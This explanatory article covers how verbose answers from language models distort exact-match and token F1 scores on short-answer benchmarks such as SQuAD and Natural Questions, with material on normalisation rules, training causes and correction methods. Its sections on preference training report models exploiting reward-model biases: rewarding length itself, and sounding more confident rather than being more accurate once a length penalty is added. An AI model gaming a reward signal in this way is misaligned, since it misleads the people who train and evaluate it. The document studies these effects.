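# Verbose language-model answers and exact-match scoring: how long answers distort short-answer accuracy, and the rules used to correct for them

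## How short-answer benchmarks score an answer

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare such programs. In a short-answer benchmark, each problem is a question with an answer of a few words, such as a name, a date or a number. Each question has at least one reference answer, called a gold answer. A script, with no human reader, compares the model's output with the gold answers as strings of characters. The model's score is the share of questions on which its output matches a gold answer.

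The usual scoring method comes from *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them, and highlighted the smallest piece of the paragraph that answered each question. For a paragraph about rain, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the gold answer is "gravity". The dataset holds 107,785 question-answer pairs.

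Three later benchmarks adopted the method, sometimes with changes. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Nearly 93% of the 200 answers the researchers checked by hand were titles of Wikipedia articles. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of real Google searches. Annotators saw each search with a Wikipedia page and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer inside it. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and about two thirds of its training answers are numbers.

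### Why the answers are short

Benchmark designers chose short answers largely because a script can score them easily. Rajpurkar and colleagues list easier evaluation as a benefit of using answers copied from a passage instead of free-form ones. Dua and colleagues limited answers in DROP to passage excerpts, numbers and dates for the same reason. A string comparison takes almost no computation and gives the same result on any machine at any time, so laboratories can compare scores without sharing a panel of judges.

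Free-form answers had proved hard to score reliably. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to two benchmarks, MS MARCO and the Chinese DuReader, that used BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences borrowed from machine translation. Systems already beat humans on DuReader by that measure, which probably reflects BLEU's weaknesses more than the systems' ability.

Gold answers are short partly because of filtering. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made the popular open version of Natural Questions, in which the system gets the question without the Wikipedia page. They kept only questions with a short answer and threw away gold answers of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because longer ones tended to look like extracts from an article.

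### Normalisation

Nobody wants to fail a model over a capital letter or a full stop. Before comparing anything, the script therefore cleans up both the output and the gold answer, a step called normalisation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, keeps a copy of the official SQuAD script, which does four things in this order:

1. It converts every letter to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation characters, without putting a space in their place.
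3. It replaces "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as separate words.
4. It collapses each run of spaces into one and trims the ends.

The order in which punctuation and articles are removed matters. The name of the Norwegian band a-ha becomes "aha" because the hyphen is removed first, so the "a" is no longer a separate word. A script that removed articles first would leave "ha".

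These steps correct for little besides typography. "Seven" and "7" remain different strings, as do "s-block" and "s block", since the first becomes "sblock". The rule that removes articles can also delete part of an answer. In *IndoNutriQA*, a benchmark of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, 67 of the 911 gold answers contain a separate "a", often as part of a nutrient's name. *IndoNutriQA* (2026) notes that exact match therefore treats "vitamin" and "vitamin A" as the same answer, and says future releases will drop the article step.

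### Exact match and the list of gold answers

Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the normalised output equals a normalised gold answer and 0 otherwise. Write $o$ for the output, $G$ for the set of gold answers to the question and $n$ for normalisation. Then

$$\mathrm{EM}(o, G) = \max_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}[\,n(o) = n(g)\,]$$

where the bold 1 stands for 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 if it fails. Taking the maximum means that one match anywhere in the list is enough. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually as a percentage.

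Benchmarks list several accepted answers to a question because people word the same answer differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers for each question in SQuAD's development and test sets. Joshi and colleagues added Wikipedia's aliases (alternative names for the same article) to any TriviaQA answer that was a Wikipedia entity. Natural Questions used five annotators for each question in its evaluation data, and its designers found that real searches often have several acceptable answers.

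Even so, humans scored only 77.0% exact match on the SQuAD test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured this by treating the second human answer to each question as a system's answer and scoring it against the others. Most of the misses came from inessential words at the start or end of an answer, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

Longer lists of gold answers are of limited help when a system writes its own sentences. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) discusses a SQuAD question about the travelling salesman problem with three gold answers, all variants of "a round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that replies "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores zero. The gold answers differ only in where the annotators started and stopped highlighting, so they don't cover rephrasings.

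Scripts also differ in how they combine an output's scores against the gold answers. SQuAD takes the maximum, while *Rank4Gen* (Fan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses SQuAD's normalisation but takes the average, which is much harsher. If the gold answers are "Paris" and "Paris, France", the output "Paris" scores 0.5 instead of 1. An output can equal only one of the distinct gold answers, so a question with four of them can never score more than 0.25.

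### Token F1

Exact match gives nothing for a near miss, so SQuAD has a second metric that gives partial credit. Token F1 splits the normalised output and gold answer at the spaces and counts the words they share. A word that occurs twice in both counts twice. With $c$ shared words, precision is the share of the output's words that are in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that are in the output:

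$$P = \frac{c}{|o|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|g|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|o|+|g|}$$

Here $|o|$ and $|g|$ are the numbers of words after normalisation. If the two strings share no words, the score is 0. If there are several gold answers, the script again keeps the highest score. In the monsoon example, the strings have two and four words and share two, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

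Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the single gold answer "Paris", and three outputs that all give the right city:

| Output | After normalisation | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | paris | 1 | 1 |
| the Paris. | paris | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of France is Paris | capital of france is paris | 0 | 0.33 |

Normalisation makes the second output match the gold answer. It removes one word from the third but leaves four that are not in the gold answer, so recall is 1, precision is 1/5, and F1 is 2/(5+1), or about 0.33. For a one-word gold answer contained in a normalised output of $m$ words, F1 is $2/(m+1)$, which falls quickly as the output gets longer. A correct reply of 29 words scores less than 0.07.

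Wrong answers can also get partial credit. Adding "Paris, France" to the gold list raises the full sentence's score to 4/7, or 0.57, but it also gives the wrong answer "Lyon, France" a score of 0.5 for having the country right. The problem is worse with numbers, since "42 yards" and "43 yards" share half their words. Dua and colleagues addressed this in DROP by setting F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the output and the gold answer don't match.

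### Systems that could not ramble

In 2016 there was little reason to worry about outputs like the third one in the table. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a system that listed candidate phrases from the passage and picked the best one. BiDAF, the neural system that Joshi and colleagues ran on TriviaQA, returned the start and end positions of the answer in a document. The system of Lee and colleagues learned from pairs of questions and answer strings, and returned a stretch of text from Wikipedia. These systems could output "The capital of France is" only if those words appeared next to the answer in the source, and their training pushed them towards stretches of text that looked like gold answers.

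The test measured, in large part, how well a system could find where the answer began and ended. The SQuAD system picked a sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time but got the exact phrase only about 40% of the time. Penalizing an extra word made sense on such a test, although strict matching already rejected some reasonable answers. Of 100 BiDAF errors that Joshi and colleagues examined, 12 were partly right, like "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars", and 3 were valid answers missing from the list of accepted ones.

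A model that writes freely can also be trained to answer in the benchmark's style. Sekharan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later edition in which many questions have no answer in the passage and the model should decline. It scored 56.88% exact match before fine-tuning (further training for the task) and 90.94% after. Some of that gain must come from learning when to decline, not just from changes in wording.

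### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Evaluators today mostly test models that were not trained on the benchmark's answers. There are two kinds of these models, and what a model writes depends heavily on its kind.

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Given a bare question, it may write an answer or another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Evaluators therefore write a prompt that the model can naturally continue with a short answer. The prompt contains a few questions, each followed by its short answer, and then the new question with the answer left blank. *Search From the Start* (2026), for instance, gave base models four worked examples before each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The examples show the expected length without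 an explicit instruction. If every example answer is two words long, a long explanation would break the pattern. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) states that base models need benchmarks that do not require following instructions.

An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, so it treats a question as a message and writes a reply. The evaluator usually puts the question into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins, and must write any length preference into the prompt. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) gave instruction-tuned models 500 TriviaQA questions this way and asked for only the answer, with no explanation. It still accepted any response that contained a gold answer, rather than requiring the whole response to match one.

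The two styles of prompting can be combined, since an instruction-tuned model also picks up patterns from examples. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, on 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Its exact-match score rose from 12.6% with the question alone to 33.9% with 64 example question-answer pairs in front, a gain of 21.3 points. Human judges accepted far more of the answers in both settings and put the gain at only 4.4 points, so the examples apparently changed mostly the wording of the answers.

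### The same four steps in 2026

The 2016 SQuAD scoring script is still used on models much newer than those it was written for. Sekharan and colleagues applied its standard normalisation to two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 85.21% and 86.66% exact match on the same 10,000 questions. These scores depend on carefully optimised prompts and a set format for declining to answer, and about half the questions were ones the model should decline, so they don't show how well either model answers a plain question. *LOTAPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to search, lists the same normalisation steps in the same order. It uses exact match for the final test and token F1 as the reward during training, so the 2016 metric also affects what the model learns to write.

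The meaning of "exact match" has varied more than the clean-up. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a "normalized string exact match" that also accepts an output containing a gold answer, so "The capital of France is Paris" would pass. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps exact match for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but adds a looser measure, on the grounds that models tend not to respond with a single answer phrase.

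## Why instruction-tuned models write long answers

An answer is verbose if it has more words than the question requires, whether or not it is correct. Language models often write far more than required. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on five question-answering datasets. On TweetQA, whose human-written answers average four tokens, GPT-3.5 averaged about 13 tokens, GPT-4o mini 23 and Llama 3.1 8B 395. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 1,672. The researchers cut every output at about 2,000 tokens, so many of Phi-3-mini's outputs probably continued until the cutoff.

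### What the extra words are

Two of the researchers labeled each stretch of text in 500 replies as one of six kinds to see what the replies consisted of.

| Kind of text | Example | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | "Paris" | about 42% |
| Helpful extra information | "It is a center of art and culture" | about 21% |
| Irrelevant text | a remark about American recipes, after "Columbus!" | about 18% |
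| Reasoning or explanation | "First, you take 2 and add another 2" | about 11.5% |
| Conversational text | "I hope that helps!" | about 5% |
| Repetition | a closing summary of the reply | the remaining 2% or so |

The amount of irrelevant text varied widely between models. Much of it came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, while replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini consisted mostly of the answer. About 19% of the replies did not begin with the answer, usually because they had a conversational opening.

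The words around an answer are its wrapper. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected many wrappers by asking 76 models questions that need only a few words. The common ones look like this:

- **Praise or a greeting:** "Great question!", "That's an excellent question!"
- **The question restated:** "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter"
- **Boilerplate about the model:** "As an AI language model"
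- **A list of facts nobody asked for:** "Here are a few quick facts about its size"
- **A second conclusion:** "In summary", followed by the answer again

They measure verbosity by counting the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?". On 126 questions of this kind, the median excess was 8.5 characters for GPT-5, 49.5 for GPT-5.2, 50.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 86.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 303 for DeepSeek V3.2. The sentence about Jupiter in the list above has an excess of about 43 characters, so several leading models of late 2025 typically added about a sentence's worth of words, which is enough to fail exact match.

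Newer models don't reliably give shorter answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the least excess length overall of the 76 models when Borisov and colleagues included vague prompts and one-line coding tasks. Across the 57 models with known release dates, verbosity rose slightly over time, with a correlation of 0.21.

### Example replies in the training data

Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to predict each reply one token at a time. Every reply ends with an end marker, which the model must also predict, so it learns when to stop. If almost no reply in the data stops after a single word, the model will give the end marker a low probability after a one-word answer such as "Paris", and will keep writing.

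This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest test is in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. They tested the company's own pipeline on models that answer questions about images. At each of three sizes, they trained two models from the same base with the same recipe, one on a public dataset and the other on DatologyAI's curated version of it.

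| Model size | Mean output, public data | Mean output, curated data | Accuracy, public data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57.3 tokens | 32.4 tokens | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 tokens | 42.1 tokens | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 tokens | 32.5 tokens | 54.9% | 69.1% |

Changing the data alone cut output length by 25% to 45% and raised accuracy. Short answers can be easier to score, so the researchers also compared the models at equal output length on the same benchmark. The curated models were still about 17.6 percentage points more accurate. Changing the training data can therefore shorten answers without lowering accuracy. But curation changed the whole mix of examples, not just the length of their replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from training on shorter replies. The experiment also used small image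 models, and the company was testing its own product.

In a smaller experiment, Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on human-written answers from two of their datasets, expecting it to learn to be brief. Its outputs instead got longer, by about 25% relative to the reference answers. They suggest that a little fine-tuning either could not override what the model had already learned or damaged its ability to stop. The second explanation seems likely because the model's outputs already ran close to the cutoff.

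### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples to copy. Developers commonly follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives the model a score to raise. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score $r$, usually under the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

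The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to pick the longer reply, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, because length is much easier to detect than quality.

Training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. In the standard setup, the ideal end point of training gives each reply $y$ to a request $x$ a probability of

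$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the new model to the old one. Take two replies that are equally good and equally likely at the start, except that one is 50 tokens longer. Suppose the reward model adds just 0.001 per token. With $\beta = 0.02$, the longer reply ends up $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely as the shorter one.

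The classic evidence is *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett trained chat models with a reward that depended only on length. According to Leavitt and colleagues' summary, this reproduced most of RLHF's apparent improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

Raters who choose longer replies aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied language models as judges and argue that longer replies win mainly because they carry more information. To correct for length bias, they compare replies of similar length. Someone chatting about Jupiter may well enjoy the extra facts, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for them.

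Surface features other than length can also earn reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and bold text among these features, and both appear in wrappers.

Not all newer reward models favour long answers, however. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models instead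 penalised the padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

### Correcting the length bias

There are two simple ways to correct a reward model, and *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses both. One is to balance the training pairs by length. The other is to split the reward into a quality part and a length part,

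$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + \rho \cdot \mathrm{len}(y)$$

and add the length part to the training loss, so that the quality part has less reason to track length.

Developers can also apply the correction while training the language model itself. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compares two such methods over repeated rounds of preference training. One subtracts a length penalty from the reward, and the other adds a length term to a method that learns directly from preference pairs. Both shortened the replies only a little.

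A length penalty can shorten replies but cause other damage. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of output. The penalty shortened replies, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, held steady. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers' explanation is that a reward model responds to many imperfect signs of quality, and when longer replies no longer earn a higher reward, training reinforces other signs more strongly, such as sounding sure.

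Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere. A terser model is therefore not necessarily better at short-answer benchmarks. Its exact-match score could rise because more of its answers fit the expected form, even while it gets fewer of them right.

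### Prompts that don't show the expected length

A zero-shot prompt contains a question and no worked examples. "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" could come from a curious child or from a benchmark script that requires a one-word answer, and nothing in the prompt shows which.

Borisov and colleagues gave models no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and asked each question on its own. Without instructions or context, models fall back on habits they learned in training. When the entire message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash replied with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the ASCII code for an asterisk.

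The experiment had no second run with clearer prompts, so it doesn't measure how much the missing cue contributed. Kamalloo and colleagues' InstructGPT result is better evidence, since adding example answers to the prompt raised exact match far more than it raised human judges' ratings. Instructions can also shorten replies, by up to 88% when Poddar and colleagues asked for only the minimal answer.

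The missing cue cannot be the only cause of long answers, however. All 76 models received the same bare questions, but their median excess ranged from 8.5 characters to more than 1,100. Because the prompt did not specify a length, each model's training determined it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so much of their output may be reasoning rather than extra text around the answer. Poddar and colleagues tested two DeepSeek reasoning models on GooAQ, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, where the reference answers average 27 tokens. The models' responses averaged 553 and 760 tokens, of which reasoning made up 53% and 73%, respectively.

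Some of this text is useful. Leavitt and colleagues compared their curated models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which reason in writing. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 was at least two points more accurate on four of eight groups of tasks, and 17.1 points more accurate on mathematics. At 4 billion parameters, it led by at least two points on only one group, although it averaged 1,284 tokens per reply against 32.5 for the curated model.

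Models also write out reasoning that looks unnecessary. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee in which models trained with RLHF wrote out long calculations, and sometimes introduced errors, even though the answers were already in the prompt.

Whether reasoning affects a benchmark score depends partly on what the scoring script receives. Some providers return the reasoning separately, so the script can compare only the final reply. Borisov and colleagues left out reasoning wherever the provider separated it, and measured the visible answers of several models with reasoning switched off and on:

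| Model | Median excess characters, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.5 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 303 | 314 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 585 | 228.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 119.5 | 1,125.5 |

For most of these models, the setting barely changed the visible answer to a simple factual question, but it changed Qwen-Plus's answer dramatically. Some of Qwen-Plus's reasoning may have been included in the reply, and a benchmark script reading the raw output would also receive it as part of the reply.

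### Uncertainty

People often talk around a question when they don't know the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models and called it verbosity compensation.

The researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions, keeping only questions whose gold answer had one to three words. Four sets required finding an answer in long documents: research papers (Qasper), several Wikipedia-style articles (LongBench), books and film scripts (NarrativeQA), and 30 documents with the answer in the middle (NQ30, from Natural Questions). The fifth turned multiple-choice questions from MMLU into open ones, with the options as hints. The prompt asked for a single phrase of three words, with no explanation and no repetition of the question. The researchers counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

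Every model broke the limit regularly. The table gives the percentage of verbose responses for five of them.

| Model | Qasper | LongBench | NarrativeQA | NQ30 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5 | 17.2 | 33.0 | 23.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.8 | 10.0 | 27.2 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 21.0 | 50.4 | 28.8 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.4 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

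The paper gives Mistral 7B an average of 74.19%, which can't be right because the model's highest figure on any single dataset is 63.81%. The abstract gives 50.40% for GPT-4, but that is GPT-4o's figure on NarrativeQA alone, and its average over the five datasets is 29.39%. The published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snigdha Sarathi Das and Zhang, 2025), omits the 50.40% figure from its abstract.

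The researchers then read verbose responses from six combinations of model and dataset and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Gold answer | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Enumeration | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Detail | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Format | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

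The most common type of verbosity varied by model and dataset. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was repeating the question on MMLU (67.86% of its verbose answers) and enumeration on Qasper (47.62%). For Llama 3 70B on Qasper, it was detail (32.87%).

Two of the responses in the table have three words or fewer. They apparently count as verbose because they contain commas or quotation marks, which SQuAD's normalisation would delete, so the frequencies include some fairly short answers. The researchers also sorted only responses that were not fully correct. The five types therefore describe how models pad wrong or incomplete answers, and are less informative about the extra words around correct ones, which exact match penalises unfairly.

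To measure uncertainty in three models with downloadable weights, the researchers used perplexity. For a response of $T$ tokens this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position $t$. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. For one commercial model they used a measure of how much its answers differ when it answers the same question several times. In all four models uncertainty rose with length, with a sharp increase at around three tokens. Verbose responses were also less accurate on average.

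Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of first token can lead to a long answer. When Llama 3 8B was asked for a sample size, "34" had 98% of the probability among the five most likely first tokens, and the model correctly answered "34,432 users". When it was asked for an average sentence length, where the gold answer was 15.5, "Average" had 48%, a quotation mark 29% and "15" only 18%, and the model wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". On their account, the model began with a safe, common word because no answer stood out. A response can't end grammatically after "Average", so more words had to follow.

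### Does uncertainty cause the length?

The correlation could have other explanations. A hard question might make a model unsure and also call for a longer reply, for example because the document gives several figures that could each be the answer. Perplexity also reflects doubt about wording as well as facts. One of the paper's examples of an uncertain response is "13 times larger", which the model wrote in quotation marks. The model gave a 59% probability to an opening quotation mark and 36% to "13", and both could lead to the same answer. The answer was wrong, but the model seems to have been unsure mainly about the punctuation.

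Length might also cause errors, rather than uncertainty causing both. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models did worse on five of six tasks when their replies were longer. Its suggested explanation is that longer replies contain more of the model's own assumptions, which cause mistakes later in the conversation. A benchmark question has no later turns, but the early part of a long answer can still cause errors in the rest of it.

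Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers and found that all five reward models scored wrong answers lower with the hedge than without it. If that is typical, preference training should discourage models from hedging openly when they are uncertain. It might not discourage extra detail or lists of candidate answers, because these look like effort, but nobody tested that in these experiments.

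The models in the 2024 study are old, and the newer measurements by Borisov and colleagues do not include uncertainty. But the newer measurements show that uncertainty can't be the main cause of long answers to easy questions. Almost any instruction-tuned model can name Jupiter as the largest planet, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all went on to give its diameter. Uncertainty is more likely to explain why a model told to use three words exceeds that limit on some questions and not others. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed, change only the information available to the model, for example by adding or removing the passage that contains the answer, and check whether the length changes.

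## How extra words turn correct answers into recorded errors

An exact-match score depends on how often a model is right and on how often the scoring rule accepts its wording when it is right. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let $c$ be its form acceptance rate, the share of those correct answers whose wording the rule accepts. Let $f$ be the share of its wrong answers that the rule marks correct. Then

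$$\mathrm{EM} = a\,c + (1-a)\,f$$

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, because the whole output has to equal a gold answer and most gold answers are right. With $f$ close to zero,

$$\mathrm{EM} \approx a \times c$$

This holds even if a model's wording is related to its knowledge. A model may well give its shortest answers to questions that are easy for it, but $c$ counts only correct answers, so it already reflects that.

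Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly. One replies with bare names and has a $c$ of 0.9, so it scores 63%. The other usually writes a sentence and has a $c$ of 0.2, so it scores 14%. A weaker model can also overtake a stronger one. Model A outscores model B whenever

$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} > \frac{a_B}{a_A}$$

If B is right 80% of the time and A only 60%, A still outscores B when its acceptance rate is more than a third higher than B's.

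Some evaluators want to measure the product. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) counts an answer only if it is both correct and in a valid format, on the grounds that a malformed output can't replace a correct one in a working system. The product is misleading when readers mistake it for $a$ alone.

Differences in $c$ may also carry over from one benchmark to the next. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, model rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. We would expect this if some models were consistently better at producing the required form, but benchmarks with the same format can also be alike in other ways.

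### What extra words cost in token F1

Token F1 gives a long correct answer some credit. For a gold answer of $n$ words inside an output of $m$ words, precision is $n/m$ and recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{n+m}$$

In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, the gold answer is "1995" and the output is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Normalisation deletes "the" and leaves seven words, so F1 is 2/(1+7), or 0.25.

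Writing $k$ for the number of extra words, so that $m = n + k$, makes the penalty easier to see:

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{1 + k/(2n)}$$

The penalty depends on the number of extra words relative to the length of the gold answer. The score falls to one half when the answer has twice as many extra words as gold words.

| Length of gold answer | 2 extra words | 6 extra words | 20 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
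| 1 word | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 words | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 words | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The same polite sentence therefore lowers the score much more on a question about a year than on one about a book title. Verbose models lose the most points on benchmarks full of numbers and single names.

Researchers sometimes use F1 to mark answers right or wrong by counting every answer that reaches a threshold as correct. When the gold answer is one word, a threshold of 0.5 allows two extra words and a threshold of 0.3 allows four. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried several thresholds on answers from eight models and compared the results with human judgments. The average correlation rose from 0.24 at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 0.3, so even the loosest threshold agreed only moderately with human judgments.

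### Twelve systems and 301 questions

The 2023 study by Kamalloo and colleagues allows $a$ and $c$ to be measured separately. They randomly chose 301 of the 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were InstructGPT with and without the 64 example question-answer pairs.

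The systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair. They could use a search engine, but they didn't know which system an answer came from or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), which a third person settled. The team then added the accepted answers to the gold lists and rescored all the systems.

The original gold answers stayed on the lists, so every exact match still counted as correct. This means $c$ is a system's exact-match score divided by its score under human judgement. The table shows six of the 12 systems.

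| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Human judgement (%) | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question alone | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 0.45 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 0.78 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 0.69 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 0.74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 0.73 |

InstructGPT (prompted without examples) and R2-D2 each answered 215 of the 301 questions correctly, but exact match accepted only 38 of InstructGPT's correct answers, compared with 159 of R2-D2's. It accepted between 69% and 78% of the correct answers from each of the ten Wikipedia systems, so it rejected more than a fifth of correct answers even from systems that gave short ones.

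In these terms, the 64 examples multiplied InstructGPT's acceptance rate by 2.5 and raised its true accuracy by only 6%.

InstructGPT with examples ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match but first by human judgment, eight questions ahead of the next best. Kamalloo and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, roughly the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Against the human ranking, $\tau$ was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

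Most of the disagreement between exact match and the human judges comes from the two InstructGPT set-ups. By the published accuracies, the two methods order 39 of the 66 pairs among the twelve systems the same way and 24 in opposite ways, with three ties. InstructGPT is in 17 of the 24 reversed pairs. Without it, the correlation for the remaining ten systems rises to about 0.64. Exact match worked tolerably well for comparing systems that answered in a similar style, but failed when one of them answered in sentences.

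A second experiment used 444 older questions from CuratedTREC, where the gold answers are patterns that allow some variation in wording. Human judges' scores were on average 9.9 points higher than pattern-matching scores, whereas on Natural Questions they were about 24 points higher than exact-match scores. Under pattern matching, a hand-engineered system from 2002 beat every modern system tested. But under human judgement, InstructGPT beat it by 1.9 points without examples in the prompt and 2.9 points with them.

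### Why correct answers failed to match

Not all of the lost answers were too long. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as a government monopoly |
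| More or less specific answer | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
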